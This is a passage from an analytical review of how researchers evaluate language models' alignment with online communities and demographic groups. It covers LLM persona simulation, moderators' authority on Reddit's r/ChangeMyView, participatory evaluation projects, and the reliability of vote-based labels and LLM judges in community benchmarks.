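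When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, whereas a blind person would probably talk about immigration itself. Angelina Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the text that models learn from. Writers seldom state their identity, so a passage that mentions blindness may well be by a sighted person. Giving GPT-4 a name common among Black Americans, instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman", often brought its answers closer to those of real members, which supports this explanation.

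The models' answers also covered a narrower range than people's on nearly every measure. 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three points on a five-point scale. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made it write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

These results are compatible with Amin and colleagues'. The 2024 study also included annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. On those tasks, the models' answers were not noticeably closer to the outsiders' imitations, and identity made little difference to anyone's answers. A model may therefore estimate quite well how many non-binary people would call a comment toxic, even if it imitates a non-binary person clumsily.

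In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested three fairly small open models on hate speech. They gave each model an identity and asked it either to judge a comment as that person or to predict how another group would judge it. When Llama 3.1 answered as a woman, its labels agreed with men's majority labels hardly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.03). Real men and women agreed far more (0.65), so the model was not reproducing a real difference between the sexes. When Llama kept the woman's identity but predicted men's judgments, its kappa with men's labels rose to 0.43. Nemo and Qwen 3 showed no such consistent gain.

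Nemo reproduced the level of agreement between men and women without reproducing the judgments of either group. Its male and female characters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68, close to the 0.65 for real men and women, but the labels of both characters agreed with those of real people no better than chance. A test-maker who checked only the agreement between the characters could have wrongly concluded that the model represented both groups well.

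Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem, as its predictions for men and for women agreed at 0.86, much more than real men and women do. Piot and Parapar warn that such high agreement may mean the predictions leave out real differences between the groups.

### A group's average and its members

A model that predicts a group's average opinion well may still predict individual members' opinions poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, gave models the demographic profiles of annotators in three datasets and asked them to predict each person's label. Across nine models with no special training for the task, the profiles raised average accuracy for individuals only from 58.7% to 58.9%, when guessing would score 50%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had labelled an item, the mean squared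 error fell from 0.191 to about 0.13.

Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as Amin and colleagues' formula. A person's label depends slightly on her demographic group and heavily on her own quirks. No single trait, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Individual quirks obscure the group's effect in a single prediction but largely cancel out in an average over dozens of people. The explanation also fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that real demographic groups were no more useful than shuffled ones for predicting individuals.

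Some of the improvement can't come from knowledge of how groups differ, though. The profiles also improved the models' estimates of how a broad crowd would judge an item, which shouldn't depend on any one annotator's profile. Perhaps a profile leads the model to predict people's judgments instead of applying a definition.

Yifan Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning helped, whereas Amin and colleagues found that it often hurt. The instructions may explain the difference. In the newer study, by Wang and colleagues, models had to estimate the crowd's view first, then consider whether a particular annotator would differ, and in the best version they reasoned explicitly about why. Amin and colleagues let the models reason in their own way, and some ended up applying definitions. A test-maker who uses a model to predict the views of a forum's regulars could first ask it how Reddit users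 in general would see an answer, then what the regulars would see differently.

The test-maker should still collect some labels from the regulars. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes estimating each group's average rating from many model labels and a small number of human ones. In a simple version of this idea, a model predicts that the regulars would remove 40% of 1,000 answers. The regulars then judge a random 100 of these and remove 55%, while the model had predicted 42% for the same 100. The model's prediction was 13 points too low on this sample, so the test-maker raises her estimate for the whole set to 53%. This corrects the average but doesn't tell her which predictions were wrong, so the model could still be wrong about a particular answer, such as the grandmother story.

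A correct prediction of a group's average can also miss how much its members disagree. Suppose the regulars of two forums rate an answer from 0 to 9, and the average on both is 4.5. On one forum, everyone gives it a 4 or a 5. On the other, half give it 0 and half give it 9. A model that predicts 4.5 for both has made no error by Strimling and colleagues' measure, even though the first forum's regulars agree that the answer is mediocre and the second's are sharply divided over it.

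For a yes/no question, the percentage gives the whole split but not the reasons. A model might correctly predict that 80% of the regulars would remove the grandmother story, but that figure doesn't show whether they would accept it with an archive reference, as a reply lower down the thread, or not at all. A regular can explain what would change her mind. She can also object to the question, or to having a model answer it for her. Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether that objection should count.

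## Who may speak for a community?

A judgment is accurate if it matches what the group thinks, but it has authority only if the group, or whoever runs it, treats it as settling the matter. A model may correctly predict that 80% of the regulars would remove the grandmother story, but that prediction doesn't remove it. Similarly, a good exit poll can predict an election to within a percentage point, but the official count decides who takes office.

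A person can judge a community's norms accurately without having the authority to enforce them. *Venire* (2024), a study of panel review for content moderation, asked people to pretend to moderate r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Some of these people may have judged as well as the real moderators, but they couldn't remove anything from the forum.

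If some rulings help to create a community's norms, the right answer to a test question about those norms depends partly on who is entitled to make the rulings. A test-maker who only wants to know what regular members think might ignore the question of authority.

### Rulings that create a norm

Suppose nobody has ever posted an audio recording on the history forum, the rules don't mention recordings, and the regulars have no settled expectation about them. A moderator removes the first one. The other moderators treat her decision as a precedent, and within a year everyone expects recordings to be removed. There was no right answer until her decision helped create one. A model that output "remove" the day before would have made a good forecast, but it could not have identified a norm that didn't exist yet.

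In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that moderators who disagree over difficult cases set precedents and reshape norms. Settling such cases may therefore be partly "constitutive", helping to form norms as well as correcting errors. However, they did not check whether later rulings followed earlier ones.

Moderators can create a norm against the majority's wishes, but only by changing what members expect of each other. Suppose the moderator removes an answer that most regulars want to keep. If the other moderators follow her decision, it settles which rule they enforce. It doesn't settle the norm in Bicchieri's sense, which depends on those expectations. If the regulars keep posting such answers and complaining about the removals, the forum has no norm that matches the moderators' rule. If the regulars come to expect each other to comply, a norm exists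 even if most of them still dislike it, as with Bicchieri's veiled women.

### Users and moderators on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView forbids users to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith. A moderator explained that the team adopted this rule because so many users disagreed that such accusations were inherently rude. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) examined in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* whether users had come to accept this rule and four others.

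The researchers surveyed 798 people who had commented on the forum. The survey covered 1,876 comments, nearly all of which other users had reported for breaking a rule. Each participant saw five and said what they would do about each as a moderator and what they thought the current moderators would do. Participants then tried to pick the forum's five rules from a list that included five fakes, and rated their support for the real ones. Finally, they reread the comments and said which rules applied. The moderators had shared their private log, so the researchers could compare the answers with real decisions.

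Users mostly liked the rules. Average support was at least 4.1 out of 5 for four of them and 3.5 for the ban on bad-faith accusations. But users often disagreed with how moderators applied the rules. The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions was only 0.15 for the rule that direct replies must challenge the original post. It was highest, at 0.45, for the rule about "deltas", the points that users award to people who persuade them.

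Users were also bad at predicting moderators' decisions. They expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported for not challenging the post, but moderators had removed 80%. Users' predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own opinions, perhaps because they had little other information. Koshy and colleagues point out that Reddit hides removed comments, which makes it hard for users to learn what counts as a violation. This limits how far rulings can create norms, since a ruling can't change the expectations of people who never see what the moderators removed.

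The survey probably overstates disagreement on the forum as a whole, because nearly every comment in it had drawn an objection and the easy cases were mostly missing. Fewer than 10% of the people invited completed it, and they tended to comment less often than other users, although adjusting for this made little difference. More active users supported the rules more strongly, but activity was not clearly related to agreement about particular comments, so a panel of regulars might not have matched the moderators much better.

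Four of the forum's 19 moderators reviewed 134 old comments, two per comment. They disagreed with each other 14% of the time and with the original decision 26% of the time. Users who saw the same comments disagreed with the original decision 30% of the time, only slightly more often. The sample was small and deliberately included awkward cases, but it suggests that a single removal is weak evidence even of what the moderators as a team think.

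### Moderators against moderators

Alipour and colleagues studied disputes within moderation teams on a much larger scale, using 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities that publish their logs. They found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment.

In 87% of the disputes, though, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot took down a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A human who restores such a comment is fixing a mistake and creates no norm. Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. (Alipour and colleagues also state that 54% involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.)

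When one human moderator reversed another, the second had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues call this a "hierarchy of competence", but it could equally reflect rank, with senior moderators feeling freer to overrule junior ones. The log is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the last action stands whether or not it was correct.

The researchers nevertheless used the last action as the reference label when testing six language models. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 (a score that gives equal weight to both verdicts) of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, where guessing would give about 0.5. Newer models might do better, but even a very good model would struggle to predict a case that had no settled answer until the last moderator acted. The models also saw only the comment and a description of the community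 and its rules, so missing context could also explain the low scores.

Scoring a model against moderators' removals measures how well it predicts their decisions. This is the right target for a tool that will assist moderators, but it doesn't show that the model can identify what members expect of each other.

Moderators can overrule most members without abusing their position. Koshy and colleagues accept that a forum may put other values, such as protecting a minority, ahead of agreement with its users. They also cite research in which people considered decisions by juries of users more just than an algorithm's, and other research in which expert panels seemed more legitimate than juries. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed how Reddit users talk about their moderators and found that users thought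 better of those who had been active members before and during their time as moderators. These findings concern whom people accept as a judge, which may have little to do with who judges most accurately.

### Who gets into the room

A test-maker can ask members directly instead of relying on moderators, but then she has to choose which members to ask. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group, regardless of what that person knows.

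A freelance journalist once offered to give Táíwò a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone. US immigration law had favoured skilled workers like his parents, and their advantages helped him get into advanced classes and then university. He contrasts the 112,000 or so Nigerian Americans with advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day.

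Companies and researchers select judges for evaluations in much the same way. A company that looks for Nigerian annotators with fluent English, a laptop and free time will find few of the 82 million. Chance and colleagues recruited their judges of reclaimed slurs through networks for AI researchers, who are hardly typical of the people those slurs target.

Táíwò also denies that suffering gives anyone a special right to decide for a group. He accepts that people can learn from oppression, particularly if they work at it together, but thinks oppression damages people more often than it teaches them.

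The natural reply is that leaving members out is worse than sampling them imperfectly. Even Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), an interview about his criticisms, opens by granting that long-excluded groups bring valuable perspectives that others may lack. Suppose 70% of a group finds a phrase insulting, but only 55% of the group's university graduates and 40% of outsiders do. A panel of graduates would underestimate the group's share by 15 points, and a panel of outsiders would underestimate it by 30.

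This reply is correct but incomplete, and Táíwò largely accepts it. He says that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. He objects that deference takes for granted who is in the room, even though a test-maker could often change that by paying people properly, working in their language or going to where they live.

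An untypical member of a community can easily point out an insult that no outsider had thought of, but she is a less reliable guide to how many other members mind it. Members who are graduates may be no closer to the rest of their group than outsiders are. Members can also object to how researchers use their answers, which is a reason to include them even when a model would predict those answers well.

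Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water source in 2014. Residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, but the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The residents needed outside help to prove that something was wrong, so they gave sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists whose laboratories could show that the agency's report was false. The emergency manager who ran the city at the time of the switch was African American, like many of the residents, but that didn't make him a good representative of their interests.

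### What members got to decide

Several research teams have given members a role in evaluating AI, but the members' power to decide things has varied a lot.

*WinoQueer* (2023) tests language models for anti-LGBTQ+ bias, drawing on a large survey of LGBTQ+ people. Respondents reported harmful things that people say about them. The researchers turned these into pairs of sentences, one about an LGBTQ+ person and a matching one about someone who isn't, and compared the probabilities a model gives them. The researchers chose this scoring method, but community members determined which prejudices the test covers.

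Most models showed substantial bias, and larger models were not significantly better or worse. Further training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community generally reduced the bias more than training on news about the community. The researchers take this as evidence that direct input from the community is valuable. But tweets also differ from news in style, and informal text may have more effect on a test made of short, blunt sentences.

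A sequel, *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024), used GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract the harmful statements from survey answers by LGBTQ+ and Jewish respondents. The researchers kept everything else, including the sentence templates, the same as in the human-made versions, so that any difference in a model's bias scores would come from the extraction. They concluded that human annotation was still necessary. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now very old, and a current model might do this job well. But the experiment replaced only the people who processed the answers. Members of both communities still filled in the surveys, so even a perfect result would not have shown that a model could replace them.

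Members had a different role in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project to find out what rules marginalised groups in the United States want chatbots to follow. The team recruited 44 people through an outside company: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. They took part in eight 90-minute online focus groups, held separately for each community.

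Participants rated sample conversations with a chatbot for appropriateness, discussed them and rated them again. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot told them that five years as a software engineer meant they were no longer "underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. Two of the researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

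The team then compared these rules with those that developers had published for three models. The table shows what percentage of each set fell into some of the main categories.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Impartiality | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Helpfulness | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

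Participants seem to have cared more about fair, well-sourced answers and less about preventing harm than the developers did. But the researchers chose the conversations and left out very toxic ones to protect participants. People who see only mildly offensive answers have less reason to ask for rules against extreme ones. The study also had no comparison group from outside these communities, and people in such a group might have asked for impartiality too.

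Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, since participants neither proposed the rules nor had to agree on them. The team did not train a model on the rules, so nobody knows whether the rules would reduce harm. The team also leaves open who should prevail in a conflict, and suggests that experts may sometimes need to overrule a community, for example to protect human rights.

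Participants had more control in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), where the researchers deliberately let them define "good representation" themselves. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that a "thin" description of a wink mentions only a closing eye, while a "thick" one explains what the wink means. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of how AI depicts cultures are thin in this sense. Local partners helped them recruit 37 people, with 15 in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts for an image generator about their own lives and judged the results individually, then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

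The researchers drew five standards from these discussions. An image could fail these by getting a physical object wrong, leaving out things people expected to see, showing the wrong subculture, combining things that don't belong together, or having unwelcome connotations. An outsider with a photograph can check whether an image shows Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly, but she is less likely to know that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara (a Sikh place of worship), or that women go to a Pakistani press club to protest, not to display their jewellery.

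The workshops also showed how hard it is for anyone to speak for a country. One Pakistani participant wanted images of women in traditional dress, which they felt represented the culture better than images of the small minority in Western clothes. Another wanted at least one image in four to show a modern woman. A third said ambassadors would want whitewashed pictures of Pakistan, while "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. Ambassadors have formal authority to represent Pakistan, but their preferences may not be typical of Pakistanis.

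Qadri and colleagues did not have outsiders judge the same images, so the claim that outsiders would do worse rests mainly on what participants said. They also did not use the results to change a model, leaving that to future work. In all three projects, community members influenced what a test or set of rules would contain, but none decided whether a model was good enough to release.

Newer projects also involve community members in designing the evaluation. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), on healthcare chatbots, had community members collect data and combined their views with those of health practitioners to create the categories and judgments. *CALMA* (2025) had two populations work out through discussion which qualities matter in a model's answers. *CALMA* also warns that unequal power among participants can distort the results, and that others could misuse a community's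 stated preferences.

### What it costs members

Members who judge or moderate often work for little or nothing. Koshy and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators do at least $3.4 million worth of work a year. Some face abuse when they enforce rules that users dislike, and many burn out. Researchers pay participants very different amounts. Bergman and colleagues paid $75 an hour, while Koshy and colleagues gave each moderator a $20 gift card for about an hour's work. The 798 people who took Koshy and colleagues' survey could supply a username for a one-in-100 chance of a $50 card, worth 50 cents on average. Low pay also makes a sample less typical of the community, because it favours people with time to spare.

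People who judge abusive text have to read it, and members of the targeted group may find it more upsetting than outsiders do. Bergman and colleagues limited this harm by leaving out the worst material, but participants then couldn't say how a chatbot should handle it. The *WinoQueer* survey drew on people's own experiences, which avoided exposing them to new insults, though recalling old ones can be painful.

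Recruiting insiders can also put them at risk. To check that judges are gay, autistic or undocumented, a test-maker has to collect information that could harm them if it leaked. Records that explain a group's private language carry the same risk, which is partly why the Chicago team kept its tweets off Mechanical Turk.

Communities have reason to be wary of researchers. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 Reddit communities. Most were uncomfortable about sharing their private logs, and only r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything. The researchers disguised the moderators' names and removed identifying details before releasing the data. Another team later posted AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView from multiple accounts to test how persuasive AI could be, according to Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*. The team told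 the moderators only afterwards and gave the users who argued with those accounts no chance to refuse.

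## Who judges in benchmarks of alignment to communities?

Koshy and colleagues negotiated with r/ChangeMyView, but researchers can't do that with each of hundreds of communities, so recent benchmarks mostly get their judgments elsewhere. Researchers often take reference labels from votes, use LLM judges to score what the votes can't settle, and hire a few people to check the LLM judges. Those people may be the only humans asked about the results, so it matters who they are and what the researchers show them.

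### Stand-ins for members

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, trained a small language model on votes from 187 subreddits (Reddit communities) and gave it the subreddit's name along with each question. They wanted subreddit members to compare its answers with those of a model that wasn't given the name, but they couldn't recruit enough members, so they recruited similar people on Prolific. For r/AskWomen they recruited women who used Reddit, and for r/Conservative they recruited conservatives who used Reddit.

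Of these annotators, 58% said they used the subreddit at least occasionally, and 13% used it daily. The newcomers first browsed it for five to ten minutes, paying attention to the vote counts. Everyone then predicted which of two answers would get more upvotes. Under the guidelines, they were to ignore their own preferences and, if unsure, imagine a typical member. This perspective-taking suits the purpose better than asking people what they like.

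Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.36 across the eight subreddits the annotators judged. Even this modest figure is probably too high. At least four people annotated each batch, with more recruited if agreement was very low, and the researchers kept the three who agreed best. This removes careless annotators, but it could also remove a daily user who disagreed with three newcomers. Annotators also flagged 14% of one model's answers and 19% of the other's as gibberish, which presumably made some comparisons easy.

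Kumar and colleagues left the science subreddits out of this check because judging them required specialised knowledge, but they kept r/AskHistorians, which they describe as expecting detailed academic answers with cited sources. Kappa was 0.35 there and 0.58 on r/history, which has no such rule. With only 30 questions per subreddit, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with newcomers recognising a pleasant answer more easily than a well-sourced one.

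At least two of the three annotators agreed with GPT-4, the study's LLM judge, 69.8% of the time. Kumar and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may be less accurate for less popular subreddits and that their annotators' guesses may not reflect what the communities prefer.

### Judging from a description

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers 6,919 subreddits, too many to recruit members from every one. In three of its four tasks, a model gets a short profile of a subreddit and must pick the comment the community preferred, predict how the upvotes were divided, or write a reply in the community's style. In the fourth, the model must identify a community from its pattern of votes. Votes supply the reference labels except for the written replies, which a panel of three LLM judges compares in pairs.

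GPT-4o wrote the profiles from each subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and the top comments on each. The compact version describes the subreddit's identity in three bullet points of at most 15 words each.

To check the panel of LLM judges, Lin and Wei hired three annotators who were proficient in English and "familiar with internet culture". The annotators compared pairs of replies using only the profile, so even a regular user of the subreddit would have had to ignore what they knew about it. The panel agreed with the annotators 97% of the time when they preferred one reply and 90% of the time when they called a tie. Lin and Wei don't report how many pairs the annotators compared or how often they agreed with each other.

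These figures show that people and models interpret a profile in much the same way, but they don't show that the profile is right. A profile of the history forum might say that members value detailed, informative answers. The grandmother story fits that description, so the annotators and the LLM judges could agree completely that the forum would welcome it. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, is one of the judges, and is one of the 17 models tested. A mistake in its profile of a subreddit would mislead everyone who relies on that profile.

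The benchmark's results suggest the profiles are incomplete. Models did better when Lin and Wei replaced the profile with raw conversations from the subreddit, which the annotators never saw. The scores for written replies also don't track the scores based on votes. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the highest rating for its replies, but was worse than every other model at matching votes to a community. One possible reason is that the researchers limited each output to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off its reasoning. Another is that a model can write in the style a profile describes without knowing what the community would vote for.

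Judging against a text makes more sense in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026), which takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a set of published country profiles. A DeepSeek model turned each norm into a situation with two possible actions. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. The documented norm is that people there don't open gifts immediately, so an annotator who has never been to Indonesia can see that "set the gift aside to open later" follows it.

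Three annotators each labelled 35 model responses as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the documented norm. They agreed with the two LLM judges 85.7% and 86.7% of the time (kappas of 0.72 and 0.73). The annotators were comparing responses with a written rule. The claim that Indonesians put gifts aside rests on the Atlas, whose accuracy this check doesn't test. Arif and colleagues accept that norms vary within countries and don't treat the profiles as universal truths.

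Their main finding is that the models often abandoned a correct answer because the prompt contradicted it. When the prompt named the country, 58% to 75% of the three models' free-form answers followed the documented norm. When it also stated a false norm for that country, the figure fell to between 16% and 43%. These were fairly small models, but an LLM judge given a mistaken profile of a subreddit may well defer to it in the same way.

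### Experts on the topic

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained models to reply like members of eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and of Russian-language groups that document a conflict on the social network VKontakte. Three "domain experts" per community compared a model's reply with a member's real reply to the same post and judged which was more relevant and which sounded more authentic. The comparisons covered 200 posts, 50 per community. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, and LLM judges matched the experts' majority decision 78.4% of the time.

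The paper never states what qualified these experts. Clinicians helped prepare the eating-disorder data, but they may not have judged the replies. An expert on eating-disorder support could be a psychiatrist, a researcher who has read thousands of posts, or someone who has posted in such groups for years. A psychiatrist would know which advice is dangerous, but a longtime poster would be more likely to notice that a reply sounds like a hospital leaflet, which is closer to what the experts had to judge.

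An earlier paper from the same institute used topic experts for both kinds of question. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on tweets from six communities concerned with dieting and body image, one of which promotes eating disorders. A single annotator with expertise in eating disorders on social media judged which tweet in each of 300 generated pairs better fitted the community, and chose the specially trained model's tweet in 248 of them. Nobody else judged these pairs, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

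Two annotators with similar expertise then marked 360 tweets as harmful or not, with a kappa of 0.45. Topic expertise is the right qualification for judging harm, because a group that glorifies anorexia has no special authority on whether its posts do harm. But it is a weaker qualification for judging whether a tweet sounds like that group, since harmful communities often use coded language that outsiders can't follow, as Chu and colleagues point out.

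Gerard and Volkova also checked their LLM judges on a different task from the one the judges later performed. In the check, experts compared a model's reply with a real one, but the published win rates come from comparing two models' replies. The new method won 54% to 58% of the time against a model simply trained on the community's posts. Even a slight bias in the LLM judges toward one method's style could account for a margin this small.

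### Experts who checked only the tone

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *HANDLE WITH CARE*, compared model-simulated comments with real comments on pandemic news in 207 subreddits. For each news post, they took up to five of the most upvoted direct comments as the community's reaction. GPT-5 then described the tone of each real and simulated comment with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "grateful".

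Three "expert annotators", whose expertise the paper doesn't specify, checked GPT-5's adjectives on 207 comments, one from each subreddit, with an acceptance rate of 96.6%. They judged whether a word suited a comment, not whether the comment was typical of the subreddit. One comment per subreddit is too few to show whether GPT-5 misreads a particular community's jokes.

Fleiss' kappa for these checks was 0.38, but Gwet's AC1 for the same answers was 0.94. Both statistics use the formula for kappa given earlier but estimate chance agreement differently. On average, the annotators accepted 95.65% of the labels, and two annotators agreed on 94.87% of them.

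- Kappa assumes that by chance two annotators would both accept or both reject a label 0.9565² + 0.0435² = 91.7% of the time, which leaves little room for them to do better.
- AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9565 × 0.0435 = 8.3%, which leaves a lot of room.

Wen and colleagues prefer AC1 because nearly all the answers were the same. They have a point, but kappa was also low because the annotators often disagreed about which of GPT-5's labels were wrong, though they agreed that most were right. Each annotator rejected between eight and ten labels, and the published agreement rates imply that any two of them rejected only three or four of the same ones. Someone who accepted every label would also have had a high AC1 with the others. Including some deliberately wrong labels would have been a better test.

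Telling a model the subreddit's name made its tone more accurate for some communities and less accurate for others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy improved for 95 subreddits and fell for 75. Wen and colleagues decline to explain the pattern because they don't know enough about the 207 communities, but regulars in those communities might be able to explain it.

### Members as judges

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, had members of five African communities judge AI-generated stories about their own communities. The 19 judges each identified with their community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language, a much stricter filter than nationality. Each practised on 20 stories, then scored about 40 more on how well they fitted the community, using a scale from 0 to 100. Each story had four illustrated parts and followed someone managing type 2 diabetes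 in daily life.

One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food, an error an outsider could have caught by looking the word up. A judge from Mozambique objected to a character wearing a hat to a hospital appointment, which Mozambicans consider disrespectful. An outsider would have been much less likely to notice that problem.

The table compares the members' scores with those of five LLM judges. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely members' scores for the same story match, relative to how much the scores vary overall. It is 1 if the members all agree on every story's score.

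| Community | Members | ICC | Members' average score | Correlation with LLM judges | LLM judges' average minus members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

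The Xichangana judges broadly agreed that the stories were bad. One complaint was that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. The judges' ICC was low because the stories' scores hardly varied, so small differences between judges had a large effect on it. The LLM judges scored the same stories about 40 points higher. Excluding this community because of its low ICC would have removed the clearest evidence that the LLM judges were wrong.

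None of the LLM judges' scores correlated significantly with the AmaXhosa judges' scores after correction for multiple tests. There were only two AmaXhosa judges, so their average score is a noisy reference, but noise explains only part of this result. The average had a reliability of 0.77, which limits even a perfect judge's correlation with it to about 0.88, the square root of the reliability. The LLM judges' correlations were far lower. However, both AmaXhosa judges were women in their late twenties, and they may have shared views that other AmaXhosa people don't hold.

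None of the 19 judges was older than 44, which is young for judging stories about type 2 diabetes. Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that so few people can't represent the range of opinion in each community. They recommend checking LLM judges separately against each community's members. If they had checked the LLM judges only on the Luo stories, they would have concluded that LLM judges work very well.

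### The judges compared

| Study | Target community | Reference label | Human judges | What they saw | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 187 subreddits (people judged 8) | Votes; GPT-4 for written answers | Matched Prolific users, 58% at least occasional users | Subreddit's name, question, two answers | Kappa 0.36; 69.8% with GPT-4 |
| Lin and Wei | 6,919 subreddits | Votes; LLM judges for written replies | Three people "familiar with internet culture" | GPT-4o's profile, question, two replies | Between people: not reported; with LLM judges: 97% (wins), 90% (ties) |
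| Arif and colleagues | 75 countries | Cultural Atlas | Three annotators | Country, documented norm, situation, response | 85.7% and 86.7% with LLM judges |
| Gerard and Volkova | Four online communities | LLM judges' preferences | Three "domain experts" per community, qualifications unstated | Post, model's reply, real reply | Alpha 0.46; 78.4% with LLM judges |
| Wen and colleagues | 207 subreddits | Top-voted comments, with tone labelled by GPT-5 | Three "expert annotators", expertise unstated | Comment and GPT-5's adjective | Kappa 0.38, AC1 0.94; 96.6% of labels accepted |
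| Ochieng and colleagues | Five African communities | Members' scores | 19 members | Illustrated stories | ICC 0.33 to 0.81; correlations with LLM judges 0.26 to 0.89 |

Only Ochieng and colleagues took their reference labels directly from people chosen because they were members of the community. The agreement figures in the other rows mostly measure how closely LLM judges agree with the people who checked them. Those people may know as little about the community as the crowdworkers who preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those of Wikipedia's editors. The Reddit benchmarks therefore depend on the votes to reflect the community's real norms.

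### How votes become labels

Kumar and colleagues use a rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to offset early comments' advantage. They compare two direct replies to the same question and count the later one as preferred if it has at least twice as many votes.

Suppose the history forum gets three answers about life in the cotton mill.

| Answer | Posted | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer with sources | 9:00 | 100 |
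| Grandmother story | 10:00 | 2,000 |
| Long essay with sources | 16:00 | 300 |

The rule produces two pairs, in which the essay and the grandmother story each beat the short answer. It doesn't pair the story with the essay, because the story has more votes but was posted six hours earlier. A model trained on these pairs learns that this forum prefers a family anecdote to a sourced answer.

If the moderators delete the story, the data are misleading in a different way, because Kumar and colleagues discard deleted comments. Only the pair of sourced answers remains, with no sign that the forum rejected anything. In a heavily moderated thread like the one Gilbert studied, vote pairs show only which of the few surviving comments voters liked best. Kumar and colleagues also exclude comments with web links, which removes answers that link to their sources.

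The rule doesn't require many votes either, so four against two would qualify. If six people each picked one of two comments at random, they would split at least this unevenly 69% of the time.

Lin and Wei estimate a whole distribution of preferences. Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 up and 5 down, or 100 up and 95 down. They estimate the hidden votes using the approval rate of the post. That rate is the same for every comment under the post, so it can't show that one comment was more divisive than another. They then calculate each comment's share of the estimated upvotes. A comment with 60% of the upvotes isn't necessarily the one 60% of members prefer, because people can upvote several comments and may never have seen the others.

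Much of the information in vote pairs isn't specific to a community. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to predict the preferred comment in each pair. Without the subreddit's name, it was right 63% to 66% of the time, depending on the topic. Adding the name raised its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The name had some effect on written answers. GPT-4 preferred answers their model wrote under a random subreddit's name to those written under the correct name only 41% to 48% of the time.

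Lin and Wei found a similar problem in the task of matching votes to a community. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the researchers hid the votes. The models could apparently identify the community from the text alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands what the community prefers.

### Learning from what stays up

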